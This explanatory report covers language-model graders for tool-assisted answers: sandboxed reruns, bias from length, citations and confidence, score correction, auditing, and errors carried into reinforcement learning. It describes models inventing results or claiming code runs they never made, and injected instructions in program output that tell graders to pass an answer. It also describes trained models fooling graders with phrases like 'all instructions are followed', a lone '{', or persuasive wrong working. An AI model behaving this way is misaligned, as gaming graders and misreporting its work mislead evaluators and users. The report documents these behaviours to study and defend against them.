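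A correct program can give a different result when the grader reruns it in a changed environment. For example, a program that calculates the refund rate over "the last 30 days" can print a different figure a week later. Prices on a website or a library's default settings may also have changed. To avoid rejecting correct answers for these reasons, a developer can save the date, the library versions and any downloaded data along with the files.

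Reusing the same random seed isn't enough for a metamorphic test that adds or removes a case. If a simulator takes its random numbers one after another, removing the third application gives its numbers to the fourth and changes every later result, so a correct program could appear to fail. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues avoid this by tying each random number to a specific application and decision, so that removing one application doesn't change the others' numbers. Their records list all these numbers, but a real business doesn't know the random numbers behind its own history.

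In the Vouch study, a Haiku grader with a sandbox cost $0.0038 and took 24.7 seconds per answer, about the same as Haiku without one. At that rate, 10,000 answers would cost $38 and take almost 69 hours if the grader handled them one at a time. That is cheap for a benchmark but slow for reinforcement learning, where training may have to wait for the verdicts. Training the grader on examples with short reasoning and few tool calls can reduce the delay. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge this way and report that it takes no longer than the text-only graders they compared it with.

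Vouch needs only about one and a half extra program runs per question, but people had to write its tests for each kind of change, and its software for reading the records relies on their fixed layout. For a single question about one shop's workbook, that preparation would take far more work than the grading itself.

Rerunning an answer's program means running code that the grader's developer didn't write. The code might delete files, contact outside systems or alter the evidence. It could also print an instruction to pass the answer, which the grader might follow. You et al. list such injected instructions among the main risks of graders with tools, and recommend strict limits on what the grader can access and do. Vouch runs every program without network access and confines it to its own folder and the system's libraries.

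Isolating the grader from the agent can make it harder to keep the environment unchanged. *sudo L7* runs its grader in the same container the agent used, so the code has the same libraries and settings, but the agent could have tampered with them. To reduce this risk, the benchmark blocks almost all network access and adds the grading criteria only after the agent has finished. The grader also sees every change the agent made, which would reveal a doctored test.

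A simpler problem is that the program may change the files it reads, and a fresh, read-only copy of the originals protects the grader against this. If E's program deleted the North sheet while running, a grader that opened the same workbook afterward would count 90 refunds in 300 orders and confirm the 30%.

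## How should a grader weigh working it cannot verify?

Many graders receive only an answer's final text, or the text and a program they can't run. Such a grader can't tell answer A from answer D, but it still has to score them.

### Five policies

Suppose a grader receives 100 answers of this kind, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. Ten of the wrong ones contain a fault the grader can see by reading, such as B's average of two rates. The developer could choose any of five policies:

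| Policy | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Answers left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the reported result | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalise whatever it cannot check | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Ignore what it cannot check and grade the rest | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain unless it sees a fault | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Require evidence that it can rerun | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The last row assumes that every model supplies its program and files, and that a rerun passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

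Trust works best when the models are nearly always right and mistakes do little harm. If 98 of the 100 answers were correct, trusting them all would pass only two wrong ones. But a grader that trusts every answer gives full marks to D's invented figure, and models sometimes report running code they never ran.

Penalising unverified results makes sense when a wrong number could do serious harm, as with a drug dose. But it also means the grader fails correct answers only because the developer didn't attach the execution record.

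Grading only the checkable parts suits long deliverables. If a grader can check 17 of a report's 20 criteria, it can score the report out of 17, as long as the developer publishes the number of criteria the grader skipped. For the refund question, however, the grader can't check the refund rate itself, so the score would depend on the method, the unit and the writing, and D could score as well as A.

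Abstaining helps if the next reviewer has more evidence, for example a person with the workbook or a tool-using grader. Otherwise, that reviewer has to guess instead. Abstaining also takes reviewers' time, and in the example they would have to look at 90 of the 100 answers.

The developer can avoid much of the problem by requiring evidence as part of the task. When Tam and colleagues tested the functions their model wrote, they counted an answer only if it came from a successful call to the function. Otherwise, the model could have earned credit for a useless function by working out the answer in text.

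Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents often find valid approaches that the developer didn't expect. A developer can follow this advice by requiring a program and its log but leaving the method open. The requirement has to be in the question, or models will fail for not following a rule they weren't given. Even then, some correct answers will fail because the evidence is incomplete, and a model without tools can't comply.

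### How much should each piece of evidence count?

The odds rule for passed tests also applies to any other feature of an answer. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is P(feature | correct) / P(feature | wrong).

Suppose 60% of answers are correct, so the prior odds are 60/40, or 1.5. If 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones show their working, the likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125. Seeing the working therefore raises the odds to about 1.69 and the probability that the answer is correct to only 63%. If 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would pass a rerun of the code, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 9.5. A pass raises the odds from 1.5 to 14.25 and the probability to 93%.

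In this example, missing working is stronger evidence than working that is present. Working is missing from 10% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the probability that the answer is correct falls from 60% to 43%. But if the user asked for only a number, every answer would lack working, so the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 60%.

A developer can estimate these ratios from answers that people have already checked, but small samples give only rough estimates. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.125 would run from about 1.0 to 1.27.

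Multiplying several likelihood ratios is valid only if the features are independent among correct answers and among wrong ones. Five independent features with a ratio of 1.125 each would raise the probability from 60% to 73%. If all five come from the same polished writing style, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability should rise only to about 63%.

The common features of a computed answer differ in how much they can tell a grader:

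- **Detailed working.** The content matters more than the amount. One wrong step can be strong evidence against an answer, while ten consistent steps are weaker evidence for it, because capable models also write consistent working when they are wrong.
- **Displayed code.** A faulty program counts heavily against an answer. A sound one counts only a little in its favour, since C and D show sound programs too.
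- **Many decimal places.** Extra digits are easy to invent, but they can help a grader that knows the number of orders. With 400 orders, only 401 of the 10,001 two-decimal percentages from 0.00% to 100.00% are possible, so a randomly invented one would pass this check about 4% of the time. B's 20% and E's 30% both pass.
- **Stated confidence.** This is useful only if the model sounds surer when it is right. A model that calls every result "exact" gives the grader no information.
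- **Disclosed limits.** A general reminder to double-check the figures may appear in every answer. "I could read only the South sheet" is specific, and it is nearly decisive evidence that 30% is not the overall rate.

A specific disclosure also helps the user, who knows what the 30% refers to and can ask for the rest. If a grader only lowers the score, E does worse with the disclosure than without it. Separate scores for correctness and honesty avoid this.

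The grader also needs a rule for turning a probability into a verdict. Suppose the penalty is 1 for either kind of wrong verdict and 0.2 for a review. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 1 − *p* for accepting it and *p* for rejecting it. The grader should therefore send the answer to a reviewer when *p* is between 20% and 80%. It would send the answer with displayed working, at 63%, to a reviewer and accept the one that passed the rerun, at 93%. If the penalty for a false acceptance were 5 instead of 1, the grader should accept only above 96%, so the second answer should also go to a reviewer.

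*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) makes a similar argument about legal research. A wrong citation can end up in a court filing and lead to sanctions, while an unnecessary review means a lawyer spends time looking something up. An accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

### How length, citations and tone affect verdicts

Graders often give presentation more or less weight than it deserves. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, with 500 pairs for each type of cue. To test formatting, they gave the wrong answer equations and step headings and left the correct one in plain text. To test authority, they added invented citations to the wrong answer. To test confidence, they made the wrong answer assertive and the correct one hesitant. To test length, they used existing pairs designed to detect a preference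 for longer answers.

The table shows how often each grader still picked the correct answer. The length and formatting tests use mathematics problems, and the other two use general-knowledge questions.

| Grader | Length | Formatting | Invented citations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 91.2% | 51.0% | 92.8% |

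Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same pairs without the cues, so some of these errors may have other causes.

Warning the graders about false authority raised their accuracy on the citation test to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. A warning about formatting slightly lowered accuracy for all three graders. Having the grader review its own verdict for bias worked better on the length test, where it raised Gemma's accuracy to 91.6%, but less well on the citation test. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 first got wrong, a warning fixed 62 and a review fixed 28. In a typical failure, the model identified the citation as fake but still called its verdict unbiased, because the answer was relevant to the question.

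False authority can also affect verdicts on mathematics. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) had five models choose among ten options and added statements that made wrong options seem authoritative. Average accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 61% to 47%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 60% to 33%, while that of its reasoning counterpart, R1, fell only from 94% to 91%. Reasoning doesn't fully explain the difference, because the accuracy of a smaller reasoning model trained from R1 fell from 57% to 38%. R1 could solve nearly all the questions, so it had less need to rely on an authority.

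Newer graders can react to the same cues in the opposite way. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of their tests compared two correct answers to the same mathematics or science question, one clearer than the other. All five models marked down the clearer answer when it contained padding, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Across the tests of length and emotional tone, the rate of choosing the clearer answer fell from 94% to 77% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 96–98% to 81–84% for the other four.

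These changes may be partly justified, because padding and an emotional tone can make an answer less clear. But the graders' instructions were to ignore length. On other questions, the newer models also tended to shift away from answers with invented citations, which may be sensible if the citations look fake.

In a small comparison, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) showed five graders and two human annotators 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. The people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five graders preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

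People can also exploit these weaknesses. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 graders tested were susceptible to persuasive language in mathematical solutions.

Tools don't make graders immune to confident claims. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four tool-using graders a false note in their instructions saying that an expert had already reviewed the agent's work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the graders' correct verdicts, depending on the model and dataset. In one case, the grader confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still marked the work as a failure. According to a second model's classification, the two Claude graders had checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals.

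More decisive wording had a larger effect, but even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. So when a grader abstains, it is safer to pass on the evidence without the grader's opinion of the answer.

Developers can also correct a grader's confidence afterwards. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a bias as a gap between the grader's confidence and people's choices within a group, such as pairs where the first answer is longer. If a grader is 80% confident in the longer answers but people prefer them only 65% of the time, the correction lowers its confidence. The correction requires human judgments, and if those people like long answers, the corrected grader will favor long answers too.

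### Exact answers against cautious ones

In pairwise grading, a grader may have to compare an exact figure it cannot verify with an answer that gives no figure. Suppose one model replies "28%" and another replies, "I couldn't open the workbook. Add up the refunds on every sheet and divide by the total number of orders."

Early graders tended to favour specific answers over ones that admitted uncertainty. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) describes a "concreteness bias" towards specific details such as numbers and citations. It also describes an "empty reference bias". When a request referred to material that the user hadn't supplied, graders preferred an answer with invented content to one that asked for the material or admitted uncertainty. Brown and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which graders penalised expressions of uncertainty.

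The graders in Yin and colleagues' confidence test, by contrast, chose the hesitant correct answer more than 92% of the time. But those questions were about general knowledge, so the graders could often judge the facts themselves, which they couldn't do with a refund rate from a private workbook.

Which answer should win depends on how likely the figure is to be right and how much harm a wrong one does. Suppose a correct figure is worth 1 to the user, a sound method without a figure is worth 0.3, and a wrong figure is worth −1. An exact answer that is correct with probability *p* is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 0.3 only when *p* is above 65%. At 60%, the answer without a figure should win. Displayed working that raises the probability to 63% doesn't change that, but a successful rerun does. The developer has to choose these values, because the grader can't infer from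 the two answers how much a mistake would harm the user.

Comparing a pair of answers can also be unfair if only one model had tools. If the developer is comparing complete products, the model that can open the workbook deserves credit for a correct figure, because that is what the user wanted. If the developer is comparing reasoning, both models need the same tools. When that isn't possible, the developer can run both models' programs, since a model without an interpreter can still write correct code.

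The grader should know which tools each model had. If a model had no interpreter, a missing log means little, but a claim to have run code is false. However, labels can influence verdicts in ways that are hard to detect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labeling an answer's source as "human" or "unknown" shifted graders' verdicts, but their explanations never mentioned the labels. A developer can swap the labels and see whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't.

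A grader could also start with a higher prior for the model that had tools, which makes sense when deciding whether to rely on a single answer. In a benchmark, though, this would build the developer's expectations into the scores, and a correct answer from the weaker model would need more evidence to win. Using the same prior for every model on a given question avoids this.

Some developers have the grader judge the two answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This removes any preference for the first or second answer, but it doesn't help the grader find out whether 28% is right.

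### What published instructions tell graders

Many published grading prompts don't let the grader express uncertainty. For example, AbstentionBench tests whether models decline to answer when they should, but its correctness prompt, reproduced in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), requires the grader to output only "correct" or "incorrect". A separate prompt determines whether the model being graded abstained, but the grader itself can't abstain.

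Prompts also differ in how they resolve doubt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt for a "strict grader", which should accept a short answer only if it matches the reference "without requiring extra assumptions". *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a more lenient prompt that has the grader consider whether any part of the answer contains the right information. Under a rule like that, "20% or 25%" could pass. The lenient grader still agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of 235 responses and with another on 86.0%.

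These graders have reference answers, so they should face less uncertainty. Without a reference, a grader that must choose between two labels may have to guess. A 2024 paper, also called *Judging the Judges*, estimated how often graders choose "correct" when they don't apply the criteria properly. The estimates were 69% for GPT-4, 99% for Llama 2 70B, and 19% for JudgeLM-7B, a model trained for grading.

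Anthropic recommends giving the grader "a way out", such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on records of AI agents' decisions, includes an optional test in which a grader judges whether the evidence is sufficient. Anyone who runs the test must report how often the grader abstains or disagrees, how much its verdicts vary when the grading is repeated, and how often its output is malformed.

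Developer guidance also recommends separating correctness from presentation. Anthropic suggests a separate grader for each dimension. Google gives similar advice because good formatting or polished writing can otherwise raise scores on unrelated criteria, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

Asking one grader for several scores in the same prompt may not be enough to get separate judgments. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between graders' scores on different criteria in the chat benchmark Arena-Hard Auto. Some correlation is natural because good answers often do well on several criteria, but scores this strongly correlated provide little separate information.

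Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends a detailed rubric, examples of passing and failing answers, and a written rationale before the verdict. If the grader can return "unknown", the examples should also include an answer with that verdict, such as one that gives a plausible refund rate but no workbook. Otherwise, the grader could learn from the examples that every answer either passes or fails.

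### Do graders abstain when they should?

Language-model graders sometimes decide on a claim without relevant evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 300 public claims, giving them evidence that fact-checkers had collected, mixed with passages about other claims. The graders could call a claim supported or refuted, report conflicting evidence, or answer that there was not enough information. In a second test, they received only the unrelated passages and still decided on 7% to 14% of the claims.

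Some of those decisions may have been right, because a model can recall facts about a public claim, though not about a private workbook.

Graders can also abstain too often. When the evidence was present, a 9-billion-parameter grader was right on 186 of the 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger graders abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

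Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a stricter procedure, in which models proposed and checked quotations and an ordinary program derived the verdict. It abstained on almost half the claims and was right on only 153 to 164. When the smaller grader's verdict was used wherever the procedure abstained, the number of correct verdicts was 195, compared with 186 for the grader alone. But asking the smaller grader five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196 at a similar cost.

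*Commit or Abstain?* found both problems in a task where models had to choose the correct legal ruling or answer that none fitted. Most text-generating models rarely abstained and often chose a wrong ruling. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, chose wrong rulings least often, but abstained on about one in four questions that had a correct option. Vouch makes a similar trade-off when it declines some correct answers to accept fewer wrong ones.

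The probabilities are useful even when the final choice is too cautious. When comparing a question that had a correct option with one that didn't, Jev and similar models gave "none" a higher probability on the question without a correct option 73% to 89% of the time. A developer can therefore change how often such a model abstains by moving the probability threshold, without retraining it.

A grader may also choose "unknown" either because the criterion doesn't apply or because it lacks evidence, and the two cases need different labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), nearly all the language models' abstentions on a set of chatbot conversations concerned one criterion, whether the chatbot recovered from errors. The human raters could answer "not applicable", and across 25 conversations, Jev gave that option a higher probability when more people had chosen it (a rank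 correlation of 0.62). A reviewer has nothing to add if the chatbot made no errors, but if the grader lacks the shop's workbook, a reviewer who has it can settle the question.

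## What do grading errors do to scores and to trained models?

A benchmark score is usually the share of answers that the grader passes. Let *p* be a model's true accuracy, *s* the share of its correct answers that pass, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that pass. The observed pass rate is then

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If a model answers 50% of questions correctly, and the grader passes 95% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, its score is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.575, or 7.5 percentage points above its true accuracy.

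False acceptances raise the score and false rejections lower it. At these rates, they cancel out when a model's true accuracy is 80%, because each then makes up 4% of all answers. Scores are too high for models below 80% and too low for models above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general break-even point, which is *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*) in this notation.

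If *s* and *f* are the same for every model, the scores still rank the models correctly, but the gaps between scores shrink. The difference between two scores is (*s* − *f*) times the difference in accuracy, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5.

### When the worse model scores higher

Suppose model X is right on 50% of questions and model Y on 60%. The grader passes 95% of each model's correct answers. It also passes 30% of X's wrong answers, which are persuasive, and 5% of Y's.

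- X scores 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.625.
- Y scores 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59.

X leads by 3.5 points although it is 10 points less accurate. Adding more questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

With tool-assisted answers, the rates can differ for reasons other than style. When its code fails, one model may invent a figure, as in answer D, while another reports the failure. A grader given only the final text will pass some of the invented figures. Giving the grader the execution record as well lowers *f* for the first model and hardly changes it for the second, so the models' ranking can depend on what the grader receives.

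*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that grading errors reversed the ranking of two real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored Gemma 3 below Qwen by 12.7 and 11.5 points, respectively. Both graders were much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen.

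### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

For the first example, the formula gives (0.575 − 0.2)/(0.95 − 0.2) = 0.5. It also recovers 50% for X and 60% for Y if the developer uses each model's own rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

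Using one pair of rates for both models does not correct their order. If the developer uses the average *f*, 17.5%, X's corrected accuracy is 58.1% and Y's is 53.5%, so X still wrongly ranks above Y, and the gap has grown from 3.5 to 4.5 points. Any shared pair of rates with *s* above *f* has this effect, because the correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same fraction. In Fiedler's biology test, shared rates widened Gemma's false deficit under Mistral Large from 12.7 to 33.0 points.

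The developer therefore has to measure *s* and *f* for each model and each type of task. Zhou and colleagues found that a grader can pass far more of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's. Rates measured on questions that come with a workbook may not apply to questions where the grader has only text.

Even separate rates are of little use if *s* and *f* are close together, because the correction divides by their difference, and a small difference magnifies every error. With separate rates for each model in the biology test, the 95% interval for the difference between models under Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Im's customer-service grader, which passed nearly everything, had a similar problem. If native scoring is correct, its *s* and *f* were only about six points apart, so a one-point error in its pass rate would shift the corrected accuracy by about 16 points.

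Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

accuracy = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on all answers − pass rate on the labelled sample).

Suppose people find 52% of a sample correct, and the grader passes 60% of the sample but 57.5% of all answers. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest. With λ = 0.77, the 2.5-point difference lowers the estimate by 1.9 points, to 50.1%. PPI++ chooses λ to reduce random error, so a poor grader gets a λ near zero and has little influence. PPI++ put Gemma ahead in biology, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8, so it did not fully solve the problem either.

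### How to audit a grader

To measure a grader's errors, someone has to determine which answers in a sample are correct, either by recomputing the results from the original files or by having an expert check them. Whoever does this should not see the grader's verdicts. The sample should include answers the grader failed as well as answers it passed, because false rejections appear only among the failed ones.

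The sample should also cover easy and hard questions separately, and separate the questions where the grader could check the computation from those where it couldn't. Suppose the grader could recompute the result for 60% of a large benchmark and had only text for the other 40%. An auditor who has all the files checks 100 answers from each group:

| Evidence the grader had | Share of benchmark | Grader's pass rate | Correct in the audit |
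|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to recompute the result | 60% | 79% | 82 of 100 |
| Final text only | 40% | 79% | 55 of 100 |

The pass rates are the same, but the accuracies are 27 points apart. These figures would arise if the grader passed 95% of correct answers in both groups, 5% of wrong answers in the first and 60% in the second. Overall accuracy is 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 55% = 71.2%, which is 8 points below the grader's score. The standard error is

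√(0.6² × 0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.4² × 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.030,

so the 95% interval is about 65% to 77%. Averaging the two groups equally would give 68.5%, because the audit took more than its share of text-only answers.

How the auditor picks the sample affects how much 200 checks can reveal. Take the first example again, with 1,000 graded answers, 50% accuracy and a pass rate of 57.5%:

- Ignoring the grader and checking 200 random answers gives a margin of about ±6.9 points.
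- Measuring *s* on 100 correct answers and *f* on 100 wrong ones, then applying the correction, gives about ±7.2 points. Lee and colleagues' variance formula includes the uncertainty in both rates as well as in the score.
- Checking 100 of the passed answers and 100 of the failed ones, then weighting each group by its size, gives about ±5.3 points.

The third method is the most precise here, but its results apply only to the batch the auditor sampled. The second method can carry over to a new batch with a different accuracy, as long as *s* and *f* stay the same. The second method also does better than human checking alone when there are many more graded answers or the grader is better. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of answers, and none was good enough to beat human checking alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an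 easier benchmark.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) advise benchmark developers to validate graders against subject experts before using them. Even a sensible design needs this check, because in their tests on essays, biology tasks and attempts to bypass safety rules, splitting the grading into separate criteria consistently did worse than one prompt with a single rubric. Anthropic and Google both recommend some form of splitting.

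### Consistent graders can be wrong

A grader that makes answer E's mistake every time will reject the correct 25% every time. Repeating the grading therefore measures the grader's consistency but not its accuracy, which requires comparing its verdicts with the truth. Im's grader nearly always repeated its verdicts but passed most of the failed episodes.

Google's guidance, as Lagonsin reports it, tests a grader's consistency and accuracy separately. Large differences between repeated scores for the same answer suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. For accuracy, the guidance recommends measures that correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's κ does, because a lenient grader looks accurate when most answers are good.

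Some "reliability" statistics don't measure the grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu built the answers from known parts, so the correct verdict on every item was certain. KR-20, a common reliability statistic, measures whether answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

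A developer who read 0.52 as the grader's reliability would therefore give the same score to a grader that never errs. In simulations with Haiku's error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Two other statistics were also low for perfect verdicts, at 0.54 to 0.68 and 0.75 to 0.85.

Zhu recommends reporting the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each checklist item. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few items could prevent many errors. These figures exclude 30 answers for which the software couldn't read all of Haiku's verdicts. Counting every missing verdict as an error would raise the overall error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%, so an audit should report unreadable verdicts too.

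### Confidence scores on a new kind of question

Some graders return a probability instead of a pass or fail. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers that get 0.8 are correct. A developer can use labelled answers from one subject to correct the probabilities, but the same correction may not work for another subject.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with 13 graders and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. They first checked whether a change in the answering model's accuracy between two tasks predicts that a correction will fail. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 on answers from a second model.

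Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, can mislead about the quality of a grader's scores. Suppose a grader gives half the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On one task, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct, so the scores match the results exactly. On another, the two percentages are swapped, so the scores are badly wrong, but accuracy is 50% on both tasks.

A few labels from the new task helped more. Afrin and Shihab counted how often a correction made the probabilities worse than leaving them alone. Platt scaling, which adjusts two numbers, made them worse in 34% of cases when fitted on another task and 12% when fitted on 16 labeled answers from the new one. Temperature scaling, which adjusts only one number, made them worse in 13% and 9% of cases, respectively. These rates are approximate because most of the graders were small and each task had only 40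 questions.

Better probabilities don't guarantee better decisions either. In one test, where answers scoring 0.5 or above were accepted, a correction fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss by more than 40%. A developer who recalibrates a grader may therefore also need a new pass mark.

### When verdicts become rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scores are the only information training uses about which answers are right, so if the grader marks a wrong answer as correct, training reinforces it just as it would a correct one.

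So *f* can change during training. Suppose accuracy stays at 50% and *s* at 95%, but the model learns to write wrong answers that pass 60% of the time instead of 20%. The pass rate rises from 57.5% to 77.5%, so the developer sees a 20-point improvement even though accuracy hasn't changed.

People can be misled in the same way, as Wen and colleagues described in their study of training on human feedback, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) cites their study as evidence that reinforcement learning can make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

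Wang tested the effect with language-model graders by training two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems. The graders saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and had to judge without reasoning first. Wang set each grader's pass mark so that it initially passed 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results after 150 training steps for the smaller model, which started at 33% accuracy.

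| Grader | Wrong answers passed, start | Wrong answers passed, steps 101–150 | Accuracy on new problems, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

False acceptances rose under every grader. Accuracy fell sharply under the weakest graders and stayed flat under the best. Within each family, the larger grader performed better, but size alone predicted performance poorly, as the results for the three largest graders show.

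Wang repeated the training with rewards for correct final answers to check whether the training method was at fault. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the graders' verdicts had kept it from improving. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with these rewards, so the graders may not explain why its accuracy failed to rise. They probably explain the large drops, which did not occur with these rewards.

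Most of the wrong answers that passed were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One correctly calculated that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest grader gave this answer an 82% chance of being correct. A grader with an interpreter could have caught the error by adding the three numbers.

Some models learn cruder tricks. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that in the first experiments, the model added phrases such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader into giving high rewards. The researchers stopped this by training the grader and adding two criteria for detecting such tricks. Huang and colleagues saw a model get past a specially trained mathematics grader by writing a single "{" or long stretches of meaningless text. The version of the grader without that special training did not have this problem.

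Better graders reduce the damage. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120B. At regular intervals, three frontier models rechecked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. Under GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under gpt-oss-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

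About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In the refund example, a grader might give full credit for "states the rate and confirms that it covers both regions" when the answer only states a rate.

The stronger grader couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. Graders that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while graders without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

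### Random errors and repeated errors

Some experiments suggest that training can tolerate many grading errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*) trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write short Python programs. The reward was the share of unit tests that each program passed, with a penalty for a missing code block. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and the researchers sometimes reversed all of the group's test results.

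Reversing the results for up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two points, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. The method compares each program with the others in its group, so fully reversing a group's results reverses the training signal from that group. If 20% of groups are reversed, they cancel an equal share of the signal from the correct 80%, which leaves 60% of the original signal on average.

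Real graders' errors are less random. If a grader accepts answer E by chance 10% of the time and rejects answer A equally often, A still earns far more reward over many attempts. But if the grader doesn't account for pandas reading only one sheet by default, it will reward E every time, and further training will strengthen the mistake.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the executed tests with graders that read the program and predicted whether each test would pass. The scores below come from running the tests on 90 separate problems. Before training, the model scored 48.7%.

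| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, reading the code | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, reading the code | 70.4% | 65.2% |

Training with the larger grader worked nearly as well as training with results from running the tests. With the smaller grader, the trained model peaked early and then got worse while the grader's rewards kept rising. There was only one run per grader, so the exact gap is uncertain. The graders could also see the tests, which is more help than a grader usually has with a question about a user's spreadsheet.

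Plesner and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to grading tool-assisted answers, but none of them tests such answers directly. Their model wrote programs as its answers rather than running code on a file and reporting the result, so it couldn't misreport an output or claim to have run code that it hadn't.

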